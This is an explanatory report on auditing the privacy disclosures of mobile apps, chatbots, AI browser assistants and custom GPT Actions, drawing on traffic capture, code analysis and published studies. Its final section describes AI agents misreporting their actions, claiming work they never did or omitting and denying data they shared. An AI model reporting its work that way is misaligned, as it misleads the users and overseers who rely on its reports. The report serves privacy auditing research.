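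An app can also encrypt data itself before sending it over the encrypted connection, and the proxy removes only the outer layer. NowSecure's *Why I Don't Trust My Kids' Apps* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells app testing, describes a children's app whose label declared no data collection or sharing. NowSecure found that the app sent an encrypted message of 7,448 characters every 30 seconds. This is suspicious because an app that collects nothing has little reason to send so much, but the size and timing of the messages don't show what they contain. To read them, a tester has to capture the data inside the app before the app encrypts it. The same method helps when an app adds a secret text to data before hashing it, because the tester can't compute those hashes in advance.

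Most apps have functions that a short test never reaches. Exploring the 50 Vision Pro apps produced 1,276 distinct requests, 3.15 times as many as leaving them idle for the same length of time. Software cannot operate the headset directly, so Xiong and colleagues mounted it on a dummy head, controlled the pointer with a small device that emulated a Bluetooth mouse, and used motors to press the buttons. Their system found 151 of the 157 violations that people had found by hand. The manual work took about 48 hours and would be hard to repeat for thousands of apps.

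AI agents that operate the screen like a user are a promising alternative to random taps. *Okara* (2026) used them on 37,349 Android apps, but to find insecure connections rather than false labels. Neither an agent nor a person can test every app. Georgiou and colleagues had to leave five apps out of their main traffic test because using them required access through an employer, a healthcare provider or another organization.

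A tracker can also receive data through an address on the app developer's own domain. The developer of the recipe app could create an address such as metrics.recipes.example and use the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, to point it to the tracker's computers. The traffic would appear to go to the developer, so a list of tracker domains would not flag it. Testers can look up where the address leads and compare the server's numerical address and the format of the requests with those of known trackers. They should also search for honey data in requests to the developer's own domains, since a label has to cover data sent there too.

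Similar lookups can show where a server is. Moran and colleagues found Spanish public-sector apps sending identifiers to domains such as traficosevilla.es, which looks like a local traffic service but was hosted outside the EU. None of these apps' policies mentioned international transfers. But the databases that match servers to countries contain errors, and a hosting company does not necessarily use the data it stores.

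A recording of a phone's traffic shows only where the phone sends data. If the developer's server receives the data and then passes it on, no lookup can identify the later recipients. Georgiou and colleagues found both direct and indirect sharing in apps with AI features. Their recording showed that the coaching app Rocky sent the text of each coaching message directly to an Amazon speech service, a recipient missing from its policy. The journaling app Rosebud sent entries to its own server, which then called AI models, so the researchers could not see which companies received them. Their one clue was a file the app downloaded, which listed a Google model, although Rosebud's policy did not include Google among its AI providers.

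Even a complete recording of a phone's traffic cannot show whether a promise never to pass data on to advertisers is being kept. Testers can also look for indirect signs that data was passed on, such as advertising mail arriving at an address they gave to only one app. Such signs can show that the promise was broken, but their absence is only weak evidence that it was kept.

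## Comparing declarations with a program's code and monitored runs

A recording of network traffic shows what data left the phone, but usually not which part of the app sent it or what the app would have sent if the tester had pressed a different button. To find out, an auditor has to look inside the program, either by reading its code without running it (static analysis) or by recording its internal behavior as it runs (dynamic analysis).

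### Reading code, monitoring runs and following data

Static analysis starts with the file that users install, which tools can translate back into roughly readable instructions. The auditor lists the sources (system functions that return personal data, such as the phone's location) and the sinks (functions that send data over the network). Software then works out which functions call each other and looks for paths that could carry data from a source to a sink. This covers code that a short test would not reach, but it shows only what the app could do with the data.

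Dynamic analysis usually relies on hooking. A tool such as Frida inserts code into a system function, and that code records the value the function returns each time the app calls it. The code also records the call stack, the chain of functions that led to the call, which often shows whether the request came from the developer's own code or an SDK. Because the hook captures the value before the app can hash or encrypt it, the auditor knows what to look for in the traffic.

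A hook on the location function shows that the app read the location, but not where the value went. Taint tracking follows the value by marking it at its source. When the program copies a marked value or calculates a new one from it, the result also carries the mark. The tool raises an alarm if marked data reaches a sink. In 2010, TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, brought this technique to phones. Static tools can follow marks along possible paths without running the app.

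Taint tracking can catch data that an app has scrambled before sending, because the mark survives the scrambling. It can miss information that passes through a decision instead of a calculation. If an app checks whether its user is in Berlin and then sends the word "yes", it has revealed the location, but "yes" was not calculated from the coordinates and may carry no mark.

### A false alarm and a missed transmission

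Suppose the recipe app's label declares no location data, but its code contains these two pieces:

```
if offers_enabled:                  # off in this app
    send(ad_network, location())

when a user posts a photo:
    send(recipe_server, photo, location())
```

The offers code came with an advertising SDK, and the developer has never turned it on. The photo code runs when someone logs in and posts a picture of a finished dish.

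Static analysis finds a path from the location to the network in both pieces of code and reports two violations. The one in the offers code is a false alarm, but the tool can't easily rule it out because the value of `offers_enabled` may come from a settings file or a server. In the dynamic test, software presses buttons for three minutes but never logs in. Neither piece runs, so the app passes even though its label is false.

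The auditor can combine the methods by trying to trigger each behavior the static analysis found. Posting a photo while monitoring the location function and the traffic would confirm the real violation. Failing to trigger the offers code would be weaker evidence that the code is inactive, since the SDK's maker might be able to turn it on remotely.

### How *Lalaine* tested 5,102 iPhone apps

*Lalaine*, by Xiao and colleagues, combined the two methods this way. They had collected 366,685 iPhone apps, far too many to run. But an iPhone app's file contains, in plain text, the names of the system functions the app calls, so they searched each file for functions that return personal data. The search took 20 hours. An earlier tool that traced paths through code took 54 minutes per app, so it would have needed about 38 years of computing time for the same collection.

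The search flagged 161,262 apps. Xiao and colleagues added apps whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, drew a sample of 6,332, and fully tested 5,102 of them. The others had defenses against jailbroken phones, hooking or traffic interception. Software found the buttons in screenshots of each app and pressed them for three minutes, while the tool Frida recorded calls to system functions and a proxy decrypted the traffic.

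To identify what an app sent, *Lalaine* searched the app's traffic for the recorded values, including in common hashed forms. In the TED app, for example, the function for the advertising identifier returned a string beginning 9F0B31E6, and the same string appeared in a request. For data that does not come from system functions, such as what users type, it searched for 197 field names, including "blood_type". In a manual check of 450 requests, this step was 99.8 percent precise.

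It then had to infer why the app sent the data, because Apple's label gives a purpose for each data type. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to choose among five purposes, such as analytics and third-party advertising. It used 13 clues, including the app's name, the recipient's domain, the contents of the request, the code that read the data and how often it did so.

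### The rule for a consistent label

*Lalaine* treats a label as a set of pairs, each consisting of a data type and a purpose, such as (device ID, analytics). Each observed transmission is also a pair, (*d*, *q*). Let *L* be the set of purposes that the label lists for *d*, and *O* the set of purposes for which the test saw the app send *d*. The transmission is consistent with the label if *q* is in *L*. If it is not, there are three possibilities:

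- **Neglect disclosure:** the label does not list *d* at all, so *L* is empty.
- **Contrary disclosure:** the label lists *d*, and at least one purpose in *L* is not in *O*.
- **Inadequate disclosure:** the label lists *d*, and every purpose in *L* is also in *O*.

Suppose an app sends a device ID for both analytics and advertising. If its label omits device IDs, that is neglect disclosure. If the label lists them only for analytics, that is inadequate disclosure, and if it lists them only for app functionality, that is contrary disclosure. A label counts as listing the data even if it uses a broader or narrower term for it.

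Whether a disclosure is classed as contrary or inadequate depends on how thorough the test was. If the app also uses the device ID to log users in, but the testing software never gets past the login screen, *O* lacks app functionality. A label that lists analytics and app functionality but omits advertising is then classed as contrary, which suggests that it makes a false statement. The label is still wrong, but only because it leaves out advertising.

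| Inconsistency | Apps, out of 5,102 | Share | Data items affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 3,281 | 64% | 11,726 |
| Contrary | 1,628 | 32% | 2,935 |
| Inadequate | 677 | 13% | 1,347 |
| At least one of these | 3,423 | 67% | |

Labels most often omitted diagnostic data, such as screen size and operating system version. They also commonly omitted user IDs, device IDs and location. In games, 97 percent of the omitted data went to third parties.

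People also tested 81 of the sampled apps by hand and found 122 wrong or missing pairs of data and purpose. *Lalaine* reported 75 pairs for the same apps, and 96 percent of them were correct, but it found only about 61 percent of those found by hand. It missed many because it could not log in or reach every screen, so the true rate for the tested apps is probably higher than 67 percent.

Xiao and colleagues had selected apps that were likely to have false labels, so the rate for iPhone apps in general is lower. They also tested a sample of 400 from the 172,365 apps that their screening had left out, and 9.75 percent of the sample had a false label. Weighting each group by its size gives a rate of roughly 40 percent for the whole collection.

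### Why the labels were wrong

Some of the errors started with SDK makers' guidance to developers. Of the 30 most popular SDKs in the collection, 18 came with a guide to filling in Apple's label, and 11 of those guides were incomplete, incorrect or vague. Flurry, an analytics SDK, collected precise location by default, but its guide did not tell developers to declare it. Xiao and colleagues found 76 apps that sent Flurry this data and had false labels. In its guide, Facebook said only that it "may" receive certain data, and 694 of the 908 apps with its SDK left that data off their labels.

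Some omissions involving an SDK are the fault of the app's developer rather than the SDK's maker. An app for members of a labor union sent fields for social security numbers, employee IDs and job locations to OneSignal, a company that delivers notifications. OneSignal receives such details only if a developer writes code to send them, so the developer should have known to declare them.

Apple's vague definitions caused other errors. For instance, each iPhone gives a developer one identifier for all of that developer's apps, and the developers of 376 apps may have left it off their labels because they did not think of it as a device ID. Another 140 apps declared coarse location but collected precise location.

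Some apps appeared to use an exception in Apple's rules, which require developers to declare data collected on web pages inside the app but not data collected while the user is browsing the open web. Banco ABC Brasil's app opened the phone's browser and put the user's exact coordinates in the web address. The page then passed them to nine domains, including some owned by LinkedIn and the advertising company Taboola. Xiao and colleagues found 169 apps that sent personal data through the browser. They call this abuse, but their test can't show whether the developers did it to avoid the label or just found a web page easier to build.

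In other cases, the named developer had not built the app. Nine companies that generate apps for customers had distributed 133 of the falsely labeled apps. The 15 made with one of these services, Appy Pie, all declared "Data Not Collected".

### Why purpose is harder to establish than flow

An auditor can observe a data flow directly by matching the value that a function returned with the value in a request. But the purpose of the flow depends on what the recipient later does with the data. A device ID sent to prevent fraud looks the same as one sent to choose an advertisement, and the recipient can use a single stored copy for both purposes.

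The auditor therefore has to rely on circumstantial evidence, which can be misleading. An earlier version of *Lalaine* describes an app for finding pet sitters that sent the user's location to its own server and received the profiles of four nearby sitters. Xiao and colleagues considered this product personalization, but their classifier chose app functionality, probably because the request also contained the user's name and verification status, which made it look like a login. People could reasonably disagree about which label is right, since the app is meant for finding sitters nearby. In another case, a shared calendar app sent a phone number to a marketing company, and the classifier chose analytics because the request was full of device details.

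Xiao and colleagues checked 1,000 of the classifier's answers by hand and agreed with 94.3 percent, but they had to judge from much the same clues as the classifier. Its training examples came from 259 apps made by Apple and other well-known companies, and people had matched the traffic with the purposes on those apps' own labels. The method therefore assumes that these companies labeled their purposes truthfully. Its accuracy figures measure agreement with informed guesses about what the recipients did with the data, not with what they actually did.

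If a developer claims to use a device ID "only for fraud prevention", an auditor could contradict the claim by finding the ID in a request to an advertising network that returns an advertisement. *Lalaine* found a similar mismatch in 347 apps, whose labels listed app functionality as the purpose for data that the classifier attributed to advertising. But if the ID goes only to a fraud-detection company or the developer's own server, the auditor can't check the claim from the phone, because nobody outside can see what else happens to the ID there. For the same reason, Xiao and colleagues did not check whether data was "linked to you". Apple's own Contacts and News apps both collect a device identifier, but according to their labels, only News links it to the user's identity.

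### What Android apps read and send

In *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024), Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues tested popular free Android apps in four rounds between September 2022 and September 2023, starting with 4,986 apps. Software operated each app for five minutes and logged in with a Google account where possible. Hooks recorded which system functions the app called, and a proxy recorded what the app sent. To compare the calls with Google's label, two researchers independently decided which data type, if any, each function returned. They agreed fully on 82 percent of the 295 functions that apps had called and settled the rest with a colleague, which left 94 functions relevant to the label.

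In the last round, 81 percent of the apps had at least one discrepancy. Sixty-nine percent read data that was missing from the "collected" part of the label, and 44 percent sent data that was missing from the "shared" part. Few developers fixed their labels. Of the 3,363 apps with a discrepancy in March 2023, only 81 had none in June.

These figures do not measure how many labels break Google's rules. Google counts data as collected when an app sends it off the phone, and as shared when the app passes it to a third party. Arkalakis and colleagues counted data as collected when an app read it, and as shared when the app sent it, because they think everything an app accesses should appear on the label. One of the functions they counted returns how hot the phone is running. A game that used it to simplify its graphics before the phone overheated would have a discrepancy even if it sent nothing.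 They also faulted Skype for sending data that its label listed as collected but not as shared, though the label was correct under Google's rules if only Skype's owner received the data.

Judging by the call stacks, third-party code such as SDKs caused 59 percent of the discrepancies in reading data, and the apps' own code caused 41 percent. The 41 percent may be somewhat too high, because the analysis attributed any library it did not recognize to the app itself. But developers' own code clearly plays a part, since 47 of 99 apps made by Google had discrepancies and none of these came from third-party code.

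Arkalakis and colleagues overstate one result when they write that 78.6 percent of the apps that ask for consent disregard the user's choice. In most of these cases, their software found no button for refusing and ended the test without making a choice. In the last round, 775 apps asked for consent. Of these, 139 (18 percent) had a discrepancy after the software refused, and another 468 had one although the software had neither agreed nor refused. Those 468 apps may break Google's rule that consent must come first, but they did not ignore a refusal.

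### Judging apps from their code alone

In *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024), Khedkar, Mondal and Bodden compared Google's labels with the text fields, calls to system functions and permission requests they found in each app's file. In a later paper, Khedkar and colleagues wrote that the study found none of the 20 most downloaded apps disclosed their data collection correctly. That summary is misleading because the researchers had picked these 20 from 70 popular apps for having labels that already seemed to declare too much or too little. So the result can't be used to estimate how common false labels are, even among popular apps.

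The verdicts on individual apps are also doubtful. Khedkar and colleagues conclude that the messaging app Signal under-reports, because its label lists only a phone number while its code can access audio, contacts, location and messages. But Google doesn't require labels to list data that stays on the phone or end-to-end encrypted data, such as Signal's messages. The researchers did not run the app, so they can't tell how much of the other data leaves the phone in a form that Signal could read.

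By contrast, Khedkar and colleagues conclude that Instagram over-reports, because its label lists every category of data and their analysis found code for only some of them. The categories they did not find included messages, which Instagram's users send each other all the time. A tool that overlooks some data collection will make an accurate label look exaggerated.

In *Detecting the Inconsistency between Android Apps' Data Collection and Google Play's Data Safety* (2025), Baalous, Althobaiti and colleagues applied a simpler static check to 4,980 Android apps and found inconsistencies in 67.7 percent. They examined the permissions each app requests and the names of its screens. They counted an app as inconsistent if it requested a sensitive permission but its label listed none of the matching data types. One of those permissions lets an app write files to the phone's storage. A drawing app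 that uses it to save a picture would have to declare files, photos, videos or audio to pass this check, even if it never connects to the internet.

### How the definition of "collection" changes the error rate

Whether an app's label is accurate can depend on the definition of data collection. For example, an imaginary photo editor requests access to contacts, photos and location, but its label declares that it collects no data. It never reads the contacts, and it edits the photos on the phone without sending them anywhere. It sends the location to the developer's server, which returns the local weather for a caption and immediately discards the location.

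| What counts as collection | Data types missing from the label |
|---|---|
| Requesting permission, as in Baalous and colleagues | 3: contacts, photos, location |
| Reading the data, as in Arkalakis and colleagues | 2: photos, location |
| Sending the data, as in *Lalaine* | 1: location |
| Sending it and keeping it longer than the request requires, as in Apple's rules | 0 |

Every study in the table would count this app's label as wrong, although it is accurate under Apple's rules. *Lalaine* follows those rules most closely, but even it could not detect that the server discards the location.

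Baalous and colleagues, Arkalakis and colleagues, and *Lalaine* report that about two-thirds of apps have undeclared or wrongly declared data collection. Their figures agree largely by coincidence, because they counted different things. Baalous and colleagues counted permissions that apps may never use, and Arkalakis and colleagues counted data that may never leave the phone. *Lalaine* counted transmissions, but mostly from apps that its screening had selected. When Moran and colleagues counted only transmissions and did not select apps for suspicious labels, they found undeclared data in 8 percent of labeled apps.

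## Audits of chatbots, AI browser assistants and add-ons

A chatbot in a web browser is a website, often with the same advertising and analytics code as an online shop, so the methods for auditing apps work on it with few changes. Instead of planting a fake contact, testers type a distinctive prompt, search the recorded traffic for it, and compare what they find with the privacy policy. The data is often more revealing than what other apps collect, because people tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and legal troubles in full sentences.

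### One prompt sent to 20 chatbots

In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues created new accounts on 20 popular chatbots and sent each the same prompt, "pregnancy test near me". They recorded the traffic until each reply was complete, then searched that traffic for the prompt, the conversation's title and web address, and the test user's name and email address, including in compressed, encoded and hashed forms.

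Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one third party; Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai did not. Google and Meta run large tracking businesses of their own, so this result is less reassuring for Gemini and Meta AI. Gemini sends the page title, which can contain words from the prompt, to Google Analytics, but this doesn't count as third-party sharing because Google owns both services.

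The most serious leaks came from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, which sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session-replay service. It records what appears on a page, including the user's prompts and the chatbot's replies, so that the site's operator can watch the visit later. ChatOn, for example, sent Clarity part of an answer recommending pharmacies, along with the user's name and email address. All three companies name some recipients of data in their privacy policies, but none names Clarity. This omission makes the lists misleading, but a list is false only if the company presents it as complete.

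Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, also uses Clarity. Jazlan and colleagues found message identifiers but no readable text in its Clarity traffic, so session replay does not have to expose the conversation.

Fifteen chatbots reportedly sent third parties a conversation's address or identifier. The count appears to include Gemini, which contacted no outside company, so 14 is probably the better figure. An identifier lets the recipient connect separate data about the same chat, though it doesn't reveal what the chat is about.

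Seven of the chatbots offer private chats. In that mode, Jazlan and colleagues saw requests to only three outside companies, and none contained the conversation or the user's identity. This is good evidence that private mode reduces tracking, but none of the three chatbots that sent text to Clarity has a private mode, and the recordings began only when the private chat did. On Claude and Mistral, the customer-support tool Intercom receives the user's name and email address as soon as the ordinary chat page loads, so it may already have identified the user before they switch modes. The notices shown when a private chat opens mostly concern storage, training and personalization, and do not promise less tracking.

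### What a single prompt misses

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including 17 for education, health or legal advice. They asked the general-purpose ones about the weather in one chat and about dentists in another, then switched between the two chats. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the full prompt. Both totals count iAsk twice because its companion mode is listed separately.

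Switching between chats can send their titles to trackers. After reading the first prompt, a chatbot typically writes a short title for the conversation and uses it as the page title, the text shown on the browser tab. Trackers routinely report the page title with each page view. The tracker may report the first view before the chatbot has written the title, but when the user opens another chat, the tracker registers a new page view and sends that chat's title.

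To find out which actions caused which leaks, Bekos and colleagues used VisibleV8, a modified browser that logs the functions each script on a page calls. They tested nine of the leaking general-purpose chatbots in separate sessions:

| Action | Chatbots that leaked a title or prompt |
|---|---|
| Submitting a prompt | 6 of 9 |
| Opening an earlier chat | 9 of 9 |
| Deleting a chat | 1 of 9 |

In these sessions, a test that ended after one prompt would have missed QuillBot, Manus and ChatOn. Only Writesonic leaked data on deletion, sending Google Analytics the title of the chat the user had just deleted. Scrolling and clicking unrelated buttons added no new recipients.

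Judging by the logs, many of these leaks also seem accidental. Most trackers read the title with the same standard functions they use on other websites, where a title might be "Men's shoes". You.com instead put the user's prompt in the page's address, which advertising scripts also report, and sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the prompt each time the user submitted one.

Such accidents would explain why the policies often describe trackers as tools for measuring page views and clicks, without mentioning conversations. Several of the companies also state that they do not sell user data or share it for targeted advertising. The traffic shows that advertising companies received conversation titles, but not whether they used the titles to target anyone.

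In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) considers five chatbot providers' "no sale" promises genuine but says the providers disclose too little about sharing data with vendors. The traffic audits support this criticism but can't confirm that the promises are genuine, because that depends on contracts and on what recipients do with the data.

A leaked conversation title is more serious if the recipient knows whose it is. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address, sometimes hashed, to a tracker. Eight of those 11 sent both kinds of data to the same company. The clearest case was AI Lawyer, a specialized service, which sent the conversation title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

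The two audits disagree about some services. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable prompts to Clarity in the earlier test, but they are not among the nine services that Bekos and colleagues found leaking prompts. The services may have changed between the tests. The earlier study also decompressed messages before searching them, which can reveal text that a plain search misses.

During the study, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that were collecting conversation data. TheLawGPT corrected its tracker's settings after Bekos and colleagues reported the leak. Six other companies acknowledged the report or forwarded it to the responsible team.

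### Cookie choices, account types and open links

Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so their results describe users who click "accept". Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined how consent and account type change the result. They tested nine AI services' websites and the Android apps that eight of them offer, and identified 44 outside organizations. Every service used at least one advertising or tracking company. Six websites and three apps disclosed conversation data, such as addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies.

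LeakyLM, a preliminary report that some of the same researchers published in May 2026, gives details for four services:

| Service | Sent whatever the user chose | Sent only after the user accepted optional cookies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Conversation address and title to Google Analytics, for free accounts | Nothing observed |
| Claude | Email address and conversation address to Intercom | Conversation address to Datadog; a cookie identifier and browser details to Meta |
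| Grok | Conversation address and title to Google | Conversation address and title to Meta and TikTok; hashed email address to TikTok |
| Perplexity | Email address and conversation address to Datadog; hashed email address to Singular | Nothing listed |

These results are from spring 2026, before ChatGPT and Grok removed trackers. Refusing cookies had a real but limited effect. The ChatGPT leak affected only people logged in to free accounts, so an auditor who tested only a paid account would have missed it.

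The harm from a leaked address depends on who can open the conversation. According to LeakyLM, addresses on Claude and ChatGPT worked only for the account's owner unless the owner had shared the chat. On Grok, anyone with the address could open a chat started by a user who was not logged in, so a tracker that received the address could have read the whole conversation. The researchers have no evidence that any tracker did. Perplexity's addresses contained roughly the first 30 characters of the user's opening question, enough to reveal the topic to someone who hadn't opened the page.

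When a user shared a conversation, Grok leaked message text to TikTok's tracker, but only if the user had accepted optional cookies. Grok created a preview image for the shared page, with a description that quoted the messages, and the tracker read that description.

LeakyLM overstates two points. It says the addresses Intercom receives from Claude are enough to access the conversations, contradicting its own finding that only the owner can open them. It also says its findings apply in private mode, but gives no separate results for private chats. The direct comparison by Jazlan and colleagues, which found no such leaks in private mode, is better evidence.

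The two groups also judge the privacy policies differently. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), one of the researchers behind the preliminary report says the policies never clearly state that conversations are among the data shared. Jazlan and colleagues praise Claude's policy for listing many recipients and describing the types of data they receive. Both judgments can be right, because a company can name a recipient without making clear that the recipient will learn which conversations a user opens.

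Perplexity removed Meta's tracker on April 3, 2026, three days after users filed a class action in the US. LeakyLM describes the lawsuit as a possible reason. Its researchers also notified xAI, the maker of Grok, but had received no reply when they published.

### Assistants that read every page

An AI browser assistant can summarize web pages and answer questions about them. It is usually an extension, a small program added to the browser, so it can read pages that a chatbot's website can't, such as a patient's medical records or a student's grades.

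In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues tested ten popular assistants for Chrome. They opened 20 websites with each assistant and asked it to summarize the page and answer a question about it, while a proxy recorded the traffic. Ten of the sites required a login, and the researchers used their own accounts, so the pages contained real private information.

Several assistants sent complete pages to their own servers, including pages with health or student records. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax website. It sent the user's questions to Google Analytics. In its Chrome Web Store listing, Merlin declared that it collected personally identifiable information and location, but did not declare website content.

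When a user asks for a summary, an assistant that summarizes pages on a remote server has to send the page there. That traffic alone doesn't show that the assistant misused the data, but it can contradict a claim that the assistant collects nothing.

Harpa's store listing said "we do not collect or sell userdata". Vekaria and colleagues recorded the assistant sending full pages, including health records and private messages. They call this a clear violation of Harpa's stated practices. Readers could see the contradiction without a traffic test, because the data disclosures in the same listing included personal information, user activity, browsing history and website content.

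The developer of Perplexity's assistant declared that it collected no data, but the assistant sent users' questions and the addresses of pages they wanted summarized to Perplexity's server. That would count as collection under the definition Google uses for Android apps, but it might not under Apple's if the server discards the data after answering. Vekaria and colleagues do not discuss this mismatch, and consider Perplexity the most privacy-friendly of the ten.

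That judgment makes sense because Perplexity's server fetches the page itself instead of receiving a copy from the user's browser. The server is not logged in as the user, so it can't access the user's medical records. Another assistant, Wiseone, requests permission on each new website.

### Testing whether an assistant builds a profile

Traffic shows that data reached a company's server, but not whether the company keeps a profile of the user. Vekaria and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by giving each assistant facts about an invented person, a rich man born in the 1980s who lives in Southern California and loves horses. They might mention living in Beverly Hills and then ask, "Do I live in Southern California?" After five pairs of facts and questions, they repeated the questions in a new tab and asked for vacation ideas. If the assistant suggested an activity with horses, they counted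 the answer as personalized.

The researchers tried conveying the facts through searches, visits to relevant pages, and summaries of those pages. In a control test, they asked the questions without giving any facts first. They ran every test three times and used the majority result, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

ChatGPT for Google and an assistant called Copilot gave the clearest results. In the control test, they identified none of the five traits in the same tab, but after the searches they identified all five and suggested activities with horses, even in a new tab. TinaMind showed no sign of remembering anything in any test.

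The results for Sider and Monica are harder to interpret. Even in the control test, both answered "yes" to the questions about being born in the 1980s and liking horses. They gave the same two positive answers after visits to relevant pages, so those answers don't show that they learned anything from the visits. The search test is more convincing because both then also identified the traits they had missed in the control test.

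A correct answer can support the claim that an assistant remembers a user, but it does not prove that the company keeps a profile on its server. Copilot stored the full chat history in the user's browser and sent it with every new question, so the model could have found the answers there. A wrong answer can't support a company's promise that it has deleted a user's data, because the company can store data that its assistant never uses.

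### Add-ons for custom GPTs

OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and connect them to outside services through add-ons called Actions. A travel GPT might use one Action to search for flights and another to check the weather. An Action's developer writes a specification that lists and briefly describes the data fields the Action accepts. The developer must also link to a privacy policy.

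In *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 119,000 GPTs and found 4,592 Actions in them. They used a language model to sort the fields in the Actions' specifications into types of data, such as email addresses, and to check whether each Action's privacy policy mentioned those types. Only 5.8 percent of Actions disclosed everything they collected, and this figure appears to count vague mentions as disclosure.

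The 5.8 percent figure is probably somewhat too low, because a single false alarm is enough to exclude an Action from it. In a manual check, about 13 percent of the inconsistencies the system reported were false alarms. For example, it sometimes did not count a search query as covered by "all user input". Partial disclosure was much more common, and almost half of the Actions disclosed more than half of their data types.

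Still, many of the policies were clearly useless. Of those that Wu and colleagues found at least four times, about a third belonged to other services, such as Google or GitHub, and 27 percent were empty. Some developers apparently did not know what they had added to their GPTs. Nearly 2 percent of the GPTs with Actions contained an Action called OpenAI Profile, which had been an example in OpenAI's tool for building GPTs.

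Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, made a similar comparison for 5,286 GPTs with Actions, using data largely from 2024:

| Disclosure in the privacy policy | GPTs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 792 | 15.0% |
| Partial or vague | 2,258 | 42.7% |
| Broken | 2,004 | 37.9% |
| Not analyzed, because the policy was not in English | 232 | 4.4% |

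"Broken" means that the policy was missing, was inaccessible or disclosed none of the personal data that the GPT could send, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the developer made a false statement. Of the 792 GPTs in the "complete" group, 753 sent no personal data through their Actions and had nothing to disclose. Only the other 39 handled personal data and disclosed all of it.

Both studies inferred data collection from specifications, much as static analysis infers it from code. A field for a phone number shows that an Action can receive one, but not that any user has provided one. The results are good evidence of what data developers asked for and failed to disclose, but not of how much they received.

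### A tool description is also an instruction

The description of an Action in a GPT affects what happens to the data, unlike a phone app's privacy label, which doesn't change how the app works. ChatGPT gives the description to the model, which uses it to decide when to call the Action and what to put in each field. An inaccurate description can therefore mislead the model as well as the user.

Carrillo and colleagues tested this by setting up three servers, each imitating a real Action, and recording what ChatGPT sent them. The weather Action received only the location the user had typed. When the prompt contained no location, ChatGPT left the field empty or omitted it, and did not fill it in from other information about the user. An Action for writing résumés had fields for many kinds of personal data, and ChatGPT filled in every one for which it found information in the prompt.

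The third Action took the user's original text as input. Its description included an instruction for the model to replace sensitive data, such as names, with asterisks, but the server received the full prompt. Anyone who read the description would have thought that the names were protected, and the Action's developer may have thought so too. The test shows that a privacy safeguard written into a description works only if the model applies it. It covered only three Actions and used prompts typed by hand, so it can't show how often this happens, and newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably.

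Tools can also receive data that the user meant for another tool, because the model handles all the tools in the same conversation. Wu and colleagues tried a GPT for healthy recipes with two Actions. The recipe finder received only the available ingredients and dietary preferences, but an advertising service received the user's entire request, including health information.

The same risks exist with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, since the model reads their descriptions too. The two studies of GPTs did not test such tools, so their percentages can't be applied here. To check a tool described as read-only, an auditor could examine its code for functions that write or delete files, and run it on a folder of test files to see whether any change. If the tool runs on its developer's server, the auditor can see only the request and the reply.

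### When the agent runs in the vendor's cloud

A proxy on the user's computer misses transfers between servers. When a GPT calls an Action, OpenAI's servers send the request to the developer's server, so it never passes through the user's browser. Carrillo and colleagues could observe these requests only because they owned the servers that received them.

An AI agent that runs in its vendor's cloud presents the same difficulty. When a user asks such an agent to book a hotel, the user's computer sends the instruction and receives progress messages and a final report, but the agent visits websites, fills in forms and calls tools from the vendor's computers. If the agent reports that it gave the guest's phone number only to the hotel, an auditor can't verify this with a recording from the user's side.

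Nine of the ten browser assistants that Vekaria and colleagues tested sent questions to their own servers, which then contacted a language model. The traffic sometimes included the name of the model the user had selected, but the researchers could not see the server pass the question on. The exception, ChatGPT for Google, contacted ChatGPT directly from the browser, so the researchers could see where questions went.

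Trackers can also receive data indirectly, through a chatbot company's servers. LeakyLM found a configuration file on Claude's website that listed eleven advertising and analytics services. Anthropic's servers were set up to forward user events to these services if the user accepted optional cookies. On Grok, a user's third message in a session triggered a report with the conversation's title and address, which xAI's server was set up to pass to Meta and TikTok. An ad blocker can't stop a transfer between servers. The files and the browser's requests are good evidence of how the companies had configured their systems, but the researchers could not record the transfers between servers.

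Data sent to a chatbot's own domain can be meant for another company's tools. Jazlan and colleagues found requests to chatgpt.com with fields used by the analytics companies Datadog and Statsig. They counted these requests as first-party traffic because the domain is ChatGPT's own. The recorded traffic can't show whether OpenAI passed the data on.

Auditors can recover part of the missing evidence by running a website that the agent visits. For example, they could build a test hotel website, give a cloud agent honey data for a booking, and log everything it submits. The log would show what the agent sent to the test website, but not what it sent to websites the auditors do not own.

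## How accurately AI agents report their own actions

When an AI agent works on its vendor's computers, the user's only record of what the agent did may be its final report. Even when a log is available, few people read dozens or hundreds of tool calls. The report's value as evidence depends on how often such reports are true.

An AI agent can misreport its actions by claiming something it never did, such as running tests, or by omitting or denying something it did, such as emailing a customer's phone number to a supplier. The accuracy of privacy claims depends mostly on whether agents disclose what they did, because these claims are denials, such as "I did not open your medical records". Researchers have measured false claims of action in thousands of runs, but the evidence on omissions and false denials comes from much smaller samples.

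An agent's report is false if it doesn't match what the agent did, and it misleads the reader whatever the agent intended. For example, an agent that reports reading a file it never opened may have lost track of its work, or it may have learned in training that confident reports get better ratings.

### False claims of a complete review

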